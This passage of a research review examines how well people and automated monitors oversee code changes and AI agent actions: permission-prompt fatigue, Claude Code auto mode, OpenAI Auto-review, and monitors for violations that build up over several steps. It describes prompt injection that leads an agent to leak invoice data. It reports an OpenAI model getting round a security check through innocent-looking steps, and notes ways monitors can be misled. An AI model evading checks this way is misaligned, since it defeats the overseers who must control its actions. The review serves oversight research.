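*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing how well reviewers catch a bug late in a change. The researchers gave 106 people, mostly software developers, a change of five files with 44 to 63 lines each. The first file contained one bug and the last contained another. The researchers swapped these two files for about half the participants.

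Fregnan and colleagues compared how often reviewers found two bugs when the file containing each bug came first or last. One bug was a condition that failed to cover a case described in the documentation. Reviewers found it 61% of the time when its file came first and 36% when it came last. The other was a missing "break" statement, which made the program run code it should have skipped. Reviewers found it 52% of the time when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could be due to chance. Fregnan and colleagues therefore report an effect only for the incomplete condition.

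The effect of position looks more general when the two bugs are considered together. Of the 50 reviewers who found exactly one bug, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 found the one in the last. If position made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. Reviewers also had the first file on screen for longer, an average of 8.6 minutes compared with 6.1 for the last. Most reviewers said afterwards that position had not affected whether they found the bugs.

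The paper's headline figure is easy to misread because it compares odds, not probabilities. The odds of finding the first bug were 64% lower when its file came last, which corresponds to the fall in probability from 61% to 36%. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites the paper as finding that bugs in the first file are 64% more likely to be detected, and does not mention that the result applies to only one of the two bugs.

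Real pull requests show a similar pattern in comments. Fregnan and colleagues found that later files received fewer comments in 219,476 pull requests from popular Java projects, even after controlling for the number of changed lines and whether the file was a test. A blog post on the same data, Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022), estimates the decline at around 16% per file. At that rate, the tenth file would get about a fifth as many comments as the first. Comments are only a rough sign of attention. *Does Order Matter?* instead examines whether position is associated with later bug fixes.

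Part of the reason may be that people tend to start at the top. In a talk summarising earlier research, Bacchelli (2022) reports that in more than half of reviews, reviewers began with the first file shown. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, so a file's name can affect how carefully reviewers read it.

This is discouraging for faults late in a long change. The change in the experiment had only about 250 lines, and reviewers were already less likely to catch a bug in the last file. Nobody has shown how far the catch rate would fall by line 1,100 of the database move. Fregnan and colleagues suggest showing the most problematic files first, or having the change's author tell reviewers where to start. That should help if someone knows which files are risky. But some file always comes last, so reordering may mostly change which bugs reviewers miss. If there are two reviewers, one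 could start from the end.

Splitting a change into several pull requests might put each file near the top of its pull request. This would work best if the reviewer took a break between pull requests, because someone who reads five in a row may be no more attentive to the fifth than to the fifth file of a single change.

### More reviewers and more sessions

A company can also reorganise reviews without splitting the code. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) tested this with a Bell Labs team that was writing a compiler for a telephone switching system. Their randomised experiment covered 88 inspections over 18 months. The code in each inspection averaged about 300 lines.

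The researchers randomly varied the number of reviewers on each team (one, two or four), the number of sessions (one or two), and, when there were two sessions, whether the author had to repair the bugs found in the first before the second began. Each session was a complete inspection by a separate team. The reviewers came mostly from a pool of 11.

Most of these variations made no difference to the number of bugs that reviewers found per 1,000 lines. Four reviewers did no better than two, and two small teams did no better than one team with the same total number of people. Lone reviewers did worse. Repairs between sessions did not reliably help, and with two-person teams they roughly doubled the median wait for the inspection meetings, to 20 working days. But only nine inspections included repairs between sessions, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether they help.

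Like the Cisco study, the experiment measured defect density. This measure is less of a problem here because the researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so no arrangement should have systematically received the worst code.

In a follow-up, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (1997), Porter and colleagues looked for what explained the differences between inspections. The size of the code, the part of the compiler it belonged to and the presence of two particular reviewers mattered most. Their statistical model accounted for about half the variation, and the number of reviewers, sessions and repairs added nothing significant. Because particular authors wrote particular parts of the compiler, the researchers could not fully separate the author's effect from the part's.

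The experiment does not test premise 1, because the researchers did not vary the size of the code. Reviewers found more bugs in longer pieces, but those presumably had more bugs to find. The experiment is still a reason to doubt that rearranging reviews will achieve much by itself, and to consider who reviews the code.

In the typical inspection with two or four reviewers, no two reviewers found the same bug while reading alone. So each must have missed a good deal, and another reviewer might catch a bug that one misses. It is less clear why four reviewers did no better than two. Porter and colleagues point out that larger teams rejected more of their members' reports at the meeting, and some of those may have been real bugs.

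### Three explanations for a size effect

Reviewers may miss more in a large change because they spend too little time on it, it overloads their memory, or it mixes several purposes. These possible causes have different remedies, and splitting the change does not address all of them.

An experiment could test whether time, mixed purposes or memory is the problem by giving reviewers the same 1,200 lines whole, split by length or split by purpose, with the same total time in each case. If time were the only problem, all three groups would catch the same share of the bugs. If mixed purposes were the problem, only splitting by purpose should help much. If memory were the problem, splitting by length should most reduce detection of bugs whose two halves end up in different pieces. The experiments above each cover part of this. They also all used code written by people, and participants in the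 Baum and Fregnan experiments reviewed unfamiliar code. Someone who oversees an agent may know the project well without knowing the new code at all.

Reviewing time is the best-supported explanation. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, reviewers spent about a fifth as much time per line on the longest change as on the small one, and those who spent longer found more. The remedy is to give reviewers more time or less code. Splitting alone adds no time, as the Cisco figures showed, but it might lead reviewers to spend more, because a large change can discourage careful reading. A developer whom Baum and Schneider interviewed for *On the Need for a New Generation of Code Review Tools* said that with a big pile to review, "the motivation is not very high".

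The evidence on memory is mixed. The large changes reduced detection most for delocalised bugs. People with better working memory found more of these bugs but did not handle large changes noticeably better. If memory is the limit, it would help to put related code side by side, for example by showing the deleted permission check next to the code that relied on it. Better search and navigation would also reduce how much the reviewer has to remember. Splitting a change helps only when both parts of the bug stay in the same piece.

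Mixing purposes in one change seems to increase false alarms more than missed bugs, though the only experiment here that isolates this effect is small. The remedy is to split changes by purpose, even if the pieces differ greatly in length. The database example would become three pull requests of 700, 300 and 200 lines rather than twelve of 100. Baum and Schneider similarly recommend leaving each change at its "smallest natural size" and improving the tools for reading those that are still large. They accept that people can review only so much well in one sitting, but warn that very small changes create overhead and duplicate work.

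## Approving agent actions one at a time

A single command is about the smallest unit a reviewer can judge. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves each command through a permission prompt, usually a line or two long, so the problems of reviewing long changes hardly arise. But there can be hundreds of prompts, so premise 2, that reviewing more units does not make each review more careless, matters most here. The evidence is mostly against that premise.

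### One dangerous prompt per session

The most direct test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced in August that an automated check would replace most permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

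The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a classifier decides, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
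| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person back up the classifier would have added almost nothing here. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. In the database example, a user who approved all 300 actions one by one would approve 250 of them after the fiftieth prompt.

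### Limits of the experiment

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the result supports a product change it was announcing. Willison (2026), a programmer who discussed the article on his blog, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps is unsafe. But he notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks that hide instructions in what the agent reads.

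The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had little at stake. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in the text and "developers" in a chart caption, so it is unclear how many could recognise a dangerous command. Lack of knowledge could explain a low rate overall, but not why the rate fell during sessions.

Differences between testers might explain the fall. Anthropic does not report whether the researchers randomly chose when the dangerous prompt appeared. If they did not, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest, and they might have missed the command whenever it appeared.

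The biggest gap in the evidence is the false-alarm rate, or how often testers refused harmless commands. Someone who refuses one prompt in 20 without reading any of them will stop 5% of the dangerous ones. In ordinary use, Claude Code users refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, the 5% of dangerous commands they stopped late in a session was hardly better than refusing at random.

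Auto mode's 89% needs the same check, since a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff, and the article treats those blocks as false alarms. The high score is therefore unlikely to come from blocking indiscriminately.

These problems make the exact numbers doubtful, but they would have to be very large for premise 2 to hold. Even if developers working on their own code were three times as careful as the testers were early on, they would still approve about half of the dangerous commands.

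### Approvals in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in its earlier article. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading, but the rate alone is weak evidence for that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 1% were dangerous.

Many users take steps to avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Most of these users had rules broad enough to allow any program in a language such as Python, which is close to having no check. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

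*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. The paper attributes this to the number of prompts and how little they tell the user. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

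People who stop approving each action may still oversee the agent. New Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's usage data. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of 9% compared with 5% for new users.

Users reject 39% of plans but approve nearly every command, which suggests that they do read some of what the agent shows them. The higher rejection rate doesn't show that they catch more faults in plans, because a user may reject a sound plan if they prefer another approach or if reading it made them realise what they wanted. Plans are also longer than commands, appear less often, and are written in ordinary language, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

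### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. A user who has approved 50 harmless commands may approve the next one without reading it.

There is evidence of a similar pattern with pull requests, a much larger unit. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people on GitHub who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers did not simply become more lenient towards everyone.

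Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But approvals usually have fewer comments than requests for corrections, however carefully the reviewer read the change. Agents also improved during 2025, so reviewers may have approved more because they found less to object to. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality.

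### Rare targets

Psychologists have studied a related problem in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in 2005 that people missed 7% of targets when the target appeared in 50% of images, and 30% when it appeared in 1%. People seem to miss even rarer targets more often. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Training doesn't remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners.

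If this carries over to agents, splitting the same work into smaller units would cause even a reviewer who never gets tired to miss more faults, because a smaller share of the units would contain one.

When targets are rare, people searching for them miss more and usually raise fewer false alarms. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that this is mostly because people demand more evidence before reporting a target, rather than because they get worse at telling a weapon from a hairdryer. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many misses were hasty. People knew that a target was there but had already answered that there wasn't one, and they corrected the mistake when given the chance. That resembles clicking "approve" by reflex, although a user can't take back an approval once the command has run. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026),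 in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute misses mainly to drifting attention.

The comparison with permission prompts is imperfect, partly because a command is a line of text that is harder to understand than to find. Feedback also differs. In several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, the rarity of targets changed people's judgement only when they learned after each answer whether it was right. Claude Code users rarely learn whether a decision was right unless something breaks.

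Anthropic's experiment cannot separate the effect of habituation from the effect of rarity. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester had repeatedly seen the same kind of prompt and had also learned that dangerous commands hardly ever appear.

### A study with fewer prompts

People refused far more in an experiment with few prompts and many bad actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, described in plain language. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on each action separately refused these seven actions 59.6% of the time, and refused the actions that the task required about 6% of the time.

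The gap between 59.6% and 13.6% is consistent with habituation and rarity, but the tasks, people and descriptions also differed. Another comparison within the study fits that explanation less well. For a second group, a model approved eight of the harmless actions, leaving ten prompts, seven of them for actions beyond the request. This group refused 53.9% of those seven, slightly less than the group with 18 prompts, so showing fewer prompts and a larger share for actions beyond the request did not raise the refusal rate. Perhaps 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone. Some participants may also have been happy with the extra actions, since 88% of those who saw every prompt let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

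### About 100 sound prompts for each bad one

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from OpenAI that show how rare bad commands can be. In its illustration of 10,000 actions by Codex, 9,280 stayed inside a *sandbox*, a restricted environment where the agent can read files, edit within a set folder and run local commands, but cannot use the network. The other 720 had to leave the sandbox, and each would have interrupted the user in manual mode. An automated reviewer approved 713 of these and rejected seven.

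If the reviewer was right every time, a person doing the same job would read about 102 safe prompts for every dangerous one. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt, and at that speed 720 prompts would take 96 minutes. At the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, the person would stop about one of the seven dangerous commands, and at the late-session rate of 5%, probably none.

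Without a sandbox to filter the actions, the same person would have to review all 10,000, which would mean about 22 hours of reading and more than 1,400 sound actions for each dangerous one. The true ratio could be higher or lower, because an automated reviewer rejects some sound actions and misses some dangerous ones.

Asking about fewer actions can therefore be safer, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. The paper compares a system that asks a person about five actions with one that asks about hundreds and reaches a malicious action after the person has stopped reading. As a rough estimate from Anthropic's rates, if people stop 17% of dangerous commands when fresh and 5% when tired, asking about only five actions is better as long as the dangerous one is among them at least 30% of the time, which even a quite poor selection method can achieve.

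### OpenAI's Auto-review

Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, hands the 720 decisions to a separate agent. When Codex asks to leave the sandbox, this agent considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. If it refuses, it gives a reason, and Codex can look for a safer way to continue. In the illustration, Codex found a safer way after four of the seven rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The user is therefore interrupted three times instead of 720, a 240-fold reduction. Trębacz and colleagues report a roughly 200-fold reduction for internal use.

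OpenAI tested Auto-review mostly on synthetic cases, because its own traffic contained too few dangerous actions. Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent had gone too far in trying to help, for example by weakening a security setting. For actions caused by *prompt injection*, where an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, it denied 99.3% of those that ran outside code or sent data away, and 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. It scored 96.1% on a third test, which counted a run as a success if Auto-review rejected at least one action in it. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 13.6% for human testers, who saw different commands.

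Auto-review checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so it cannot stop harm the agent does inside it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent. In adversarial tests, people and models sometimes misled Auto-review into approving commands. OpenAI does not expect this kind of system to ever offer guarantees.

### Anthropic's auto mode

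Claude Code's auto mode checks actions depending on their type. File reads need no check, and neither do edits to project files, because the user can review those edits later. A classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands, so neither can bias it toward approval. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

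The classifier's catch rate depends heavily on the test. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the version described in Anthropic's earlier article missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the cases it missed, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. More than a third of the actions that changed something were file edits within the project, which the classifier never checked, but it also missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it did check.

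Anthropic has since improved the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, cutting its miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

In the database example, neither product would catch the deleted permission check, because the agent removed it by editing a project file. Someone would have to catch it in the pull request. Both products would send the upload to their automated reviewer, but the reviewer may have to connect it to the earlier step that copied customer records to recognise it as a leak.

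### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared harm in real use. It had a model grade the severity of any harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

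This is weaker evidence for auto mode than it seems. Users chose their own mode, and those doing risky work may have preferred manual approval, which Anthropic recommends for such work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate. Anthropic does not report what share of each kind of session the system flagged.

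### Commands that hide their effects

Even a fully attentive reviewer can't always judge a command from its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears old build files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project. In one project it removes files that the next build will recreate, and in another it removes the source code. This counts against premise 3, that a small unit still contains what a reviewer needs to recognise the fault.

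To measure the problem, the researchers built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that destroyed a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without any approval step, 72% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With auto mode, 63% did. The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so Anthropic's own classifier might do better.

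Their own system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox first and shows a reviewing model a report of what happened, such as which files changed. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state. With the report, the model blocked the harmful command in 84% of dangerous tasks and blocked 1% of the safe twins. Without the report, the same model blocked 62% of the safe twins because it could not tell them apart from the dangerous ones. The report adds little to read, with a median length under one kilobyte on a separate set of 682 tasks. But Caper can undo only what happens inside the sandbox, so it must block network access while it tests a command.

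## Harm that only shows across several steps

Approving a command can be a mistake even when it does exactly what its text suggests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions, copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and then asks to send that file to the auditor. Someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it, because the agent may send files, the user has approved the auditor, and the file name looks normal.

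A violation is *local* if a reviewer can recognise it from the proposed action alone, as when an agent tries to send a file to a prohibited recipient. It is *cumulative* if a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the action to earlier steps. The upload in the database example is cumulative, because only an earlier step shows that the file holds customer records.

Premise 3 is that a small unit still contains what a reviewer needs to recognise the fault. It can therefore hold for local violations, but it fails for cumulative ones. Reading a unit more carefully doesn't help if the decisive fact is in another unit.

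Cumulative violations can happen without an attacker. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. Three $90 purchases in one day each pass the first limit, but they total $270 and exceed the daily one. In another example, an insurer requires a manager to see any account with more than $250,000 in past losses. The agent checks an account when the total is $210,000, a later document adds $75,000, and nobody checks again. These examples are hypothetical, and the paper proposes a detection system without testing it. But they show that the missing context varies, since the purchasing check needs a running total, while the insurer only has to repeat its check once the figure is final.

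### Tracking where data came from

The invoice case needs a record of what went into the file. Security researchers have worked on this problem for decades under the name *information-flow control*, which restricts where data may go after a program has read it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces the idea to Denning's 1976 work. CaMeL, a recent version for agents, separates the agent's planning from its handling of data. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), CaMeL tracks which values depend on which others and checks the rules whenever the agent calls a tool.

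Systems like CaMeL enforce rules automatically. Hossain and colleagues use similar tracking to inform a person, in an approval screen they call the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It works as follows:

1. A recorder outside the agent's control logs each tool call, with its actual arguments and effects. It ignores the agent's own account of what it did.
2. A tracker links files and data, noting what the agent derived from what, what it copied where, and who gained access. A new file inherits the sources of everything the agent read to write it. If L(z) is the set of sources behind a file z, and the agent writes a new file from z₁ and z₂, the new file's set includes all of L(z₁) and L(z₂).
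3. Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor works out the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps. In the invoice case, the auditor would receive a file that the agent built from raw invoice rows.
4. The monitor compares this effect with the user's limits and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".
5. The approval screen shows the user's original wording, the exact action and the file's history, with a sentence stating the combined effect just above the buttons. It also highlights the logged events behind that sentence, which the reviewer can open. It does not show the monitor's verdict, so the reviewer has to judge whether the effect breaks the user's limits.

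The inheritance rule in the second step is deliberately cautious. A file of summary totals has the raw rows among its sources, because the agent had to read them to add them up. A monitor that used only this rule and blocked every file with raw rows among its sources would block the file the user asked for. Hossain and colleagues therefore apply the "summary totals only" limit to how the agent derived the file, so the record has to show whether the agent added the rows up or copied them.

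Restrictions that only accumulate can also leave an agent stuck. After it reads one confidential document, everything it writes may count as confidential, so it can no longer send anything. *APPA* (2026) addresses this by giving the agent approved ways to continue after a block, whereas other systems stop the task.

### Four ways of showing the same request

To test the ledger, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and divided them among four approval screens. Each person judged 12 requests, for 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests broke the user's limits, and two-thirds of those violations were cumulative.

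The plain prompt gave a short description of the action. The second screen added the exact arguments, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original limits and a full chronological log of earlier events. The ledger contained the same facts as the log but connected the relevant ones.

| | Plain prompt | Exact action | Full log | Ledger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
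| Sound requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points, and 22.5 of those points came from giving reviewers the full log instead of the plain prompt. Reviewers with more information refused only slightly more sound requests, so they had mostly become better at telling sound requests from unsafe ones. They also took about twice as long.

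The evidence that organising the information helps is weaker. People approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences such as task type and length, Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. The ledger may therefore have had no effect on unsafe approvals, though people decided about five seconds faster with it.

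With the ledger, unsafe approvals fell by about 9 points for cumulative violations and 8 for local ones. If the ledger works by sparing people from piecing the history together, it should help mainly with cumulative violations, because local ones have no history to piece together. The groups are too small to rule out a real difference between the two drops.

The ledger didn't help people catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved 7 of 30 with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a chain running through several files, and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step derivation. People using the log approved 23% of these cases, compared with 33% of unsafe requests overall, so the cases were not unusually hard for them.

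Real reviewers would probably do worse than these volunteers, because far fewer than half of real requests are violations, and people who approve many harmless requests tend to stop reading. At 33 seconds each, the 300 actions in the database move would take nearly three hours to review, so a company could realistically use such a screen only for selected actions.

### How well the monitor finds violations

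The volunteers saw correct statements of the combined effect. In real use, the monitor would have to detect that effect itself, and reviewers would get no warning from the ledger about connections the monitor missed.

Hossain and colleagues separately tested the monitor on 120 points in simulated runs where the next action broke the user's limits. It detected 107 of these violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It caught 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. On 120 matching cases where the next action was sound, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. All 240 cases were variants of 24 pairs of scenarios, so they provide less evidence than 240 independent cases would.

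When the researchers let the monitor block actions without asking anyone, it prevented most of the harm. Without blocking, two small open models acting as agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs that contained an attack. Blocking reduced those totals to 6 and 7, but each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

In this test, 96% of the monitor's alerts were correct, but only because half of the cases were violations. OpenAI's illustration of Codex's requests to leave its sandbox has about 100 sound requests for every dangerous one. At that ratio, the same error rates would make about one alert in six correct. The workload might still be manageable, since the monitor would flag only about 5% of requests.

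### Single steps compared with whole runs

Several studies from 2026 compare checks on isolated steps with checks that use the history of the run. In one of them, *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) ran agents on 40 simulated tasks and tested different monitors on 72 of the runs.

| Monitor | Violating runs caught | Sound runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model judging each step alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
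| Same model, with the three latest actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Monitor tracking cumulative risk | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The third monitor tracked the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and whether its actions were reversible. This monitor's rules also defined what counted as a violation, which gave it an advantage. For example, emailing outsiders after reading sensitive data counted as a violation even if the agent had removed everything sensitive from the email.

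The monitor also had access to the task type. Every communication task and 80% of data-handling tasks ended in a violation, compared with 3 to 4% of the technical tasks. Across all 357 runs in the study, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run without examining any steps would have caught 97% of violations and flagged 12% of sound runs. This is about as good as the monitor, so the experiment provides almost no evidence that tracking history helped.

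*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison. An agent was given a calendar task with a limit on total disclosure. Without a guard, it exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task, it exceeded it in 20. A guard that tracked everything disclosed so far stopped all the violations and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. This is unsurprising, since that guard enforced the same limit the researchers were measuring. But it shows that a reviewer who sees one action at a time can catch this kind of violation if each action comes with a running total.

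Guard models that are good at judging whole runs may still be bad at judging the next step. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models on both tasks. AgentDoG judged 74% of finished runs correctly but only 53% of single steps, while TS-Guard scored 72% and 84%. The two tests used different data, so they can't show which task is harder. Zheng and colleagues trained their own model on both finished runs and proposed actions with their preceding history, and it scored 83% and 85%. A company that wants to check actions before they happen should therefore not rely on a guard's score on finished runs.

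OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a model built for very long tasks. In one case, a security check blocked the model, and the model got around it through a series of steps, each of which could look acceptable. OpenAI then added a monitor that follows the whole run as it develops and can pause it and alert the user. When the company replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the model's unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low-severity. The paper gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate.

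### Stopping a run too early

A monitor that sees the history can also become suspicious too soon. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,139 simulated runs that were heading towards harm. The models saw each run one turn at a time, along with all earlier turns, and had to decide when to interrupt. On average, they interrupted 46.6% of runs before there was any sign of danger and only 0.4% too late. The best model, GPT-4o, interrupted at the right time and correctly identified the danger in 40.7% of runs. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may have better timing.

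*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks three points in each unsafe run: the first visible sign of risk, the step that breaks the rule, and the last step at which stopping still prevents the harm. To teach a monitor when to intervene, the training rewards it for letting the agent continue before the first sign, asking the user once there is a sign, and stopping the agent while that can still prevent the harm. In the invoice case, the agent has to read the raw rows to calculate the totals, so stopping it there would block legitimate work. The first sign of risk is the copying of those rows into report.csv. Sending the file is both the step that breaks the rule and the last chance to intervene.

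False alarms also add up over a long run. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of sound steps and its errors are independent, about 95% of sound 300-step runs will have at least one false alarm. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which tested monitors on written reasoning, warns that repeated decisions like these can make unnecessary interruptions prohibitive.

### Harm spread over many runs

Some harm is visible only across many separate runs. For example, a user who asks an agent to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. A single click looks the same in both cases.

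*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic looks for such patterns. A model first summarizes each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. A model then reads up to hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern and any possible harm, citing representative interactions. If a human reviewer agrees that the report looks concerning, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

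Anthropic staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. Sumers and colleagues call the reports on overall patterns highly reliable but don't say what share of harmful users the system found.

Layered summaries work well for catching a click farm because the evidence repeats. If a summary leaves out one click, hundreds of other clicks remain. The invoice case depends on a single fact, so a summary that omits it hides the violation. Kurady and colleagues describe a similar problem in a hypothetical insurance file with five facts that matter to the decision. Each of three successive summaries is faithful to the one before, but only one of the five facts reaches the person who approves the account. Links to the original material help only if the reviewer has a reason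 to open them.

Pandey and colleagues examine violations that reviewers cannot find by reading one run, even in full. Suppose a scheduling assistant is allowed to use the fact that someone is busy, but not the reason. It offers one free slot when the person has an ordinary meeting and a different one when they have a confidential interview. Either offer is fine by itself, so a reviewer can only tell that the private reason affected the choice by comparing the two runs.

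One paper proves that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't catch any violation of a rule about how two runs differ. Each run is acceptable on its own, so flagging either one would be a false alarm. In the paper's experiment, eight of nine models never blocked a scheduling violation when they checked one action at a time, and the ninth blocked it in 3 of 30 trials. When shown both runs, eight models caught it every time and one caught it in 17 of 30 trials. It's unclear how often real agents commit such violations, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed none in 80 test runs.

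### What has to accompany a small unit

A company can still review actions one at a time if each comes with the user's original limits, the relevant history and the origin of the data. Hossain and colleagues measured how much each contributes by removing parts of their monitor and retesting it on the 80 cumulative violations.

| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations caught |
| --- | --- |
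| Complete | 86% |
| Without links between files and their sources | 60% |
| Without the user's limits | 38% |
| Without the accumulated record of earlier steps | 20% |

Removing the user's limits also raised the number of false alarms from 5 to 15 in 120 sound cases, so a general warning that an action is sensitive is a poor substitute for the user's own words. The log has to be complete too, because the monitor caught only 64% of cumulative violations when some events were missing.

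In the database move, the reviewer of the upload needs only two extra facts: customer records must stay inside the company, and the temporary file contains them. The request doesn't need to include the other 298 steps. But someone must already have stated the rule, and if different people review different actions, the upload's reviewer must receive both the rule and the file's history.

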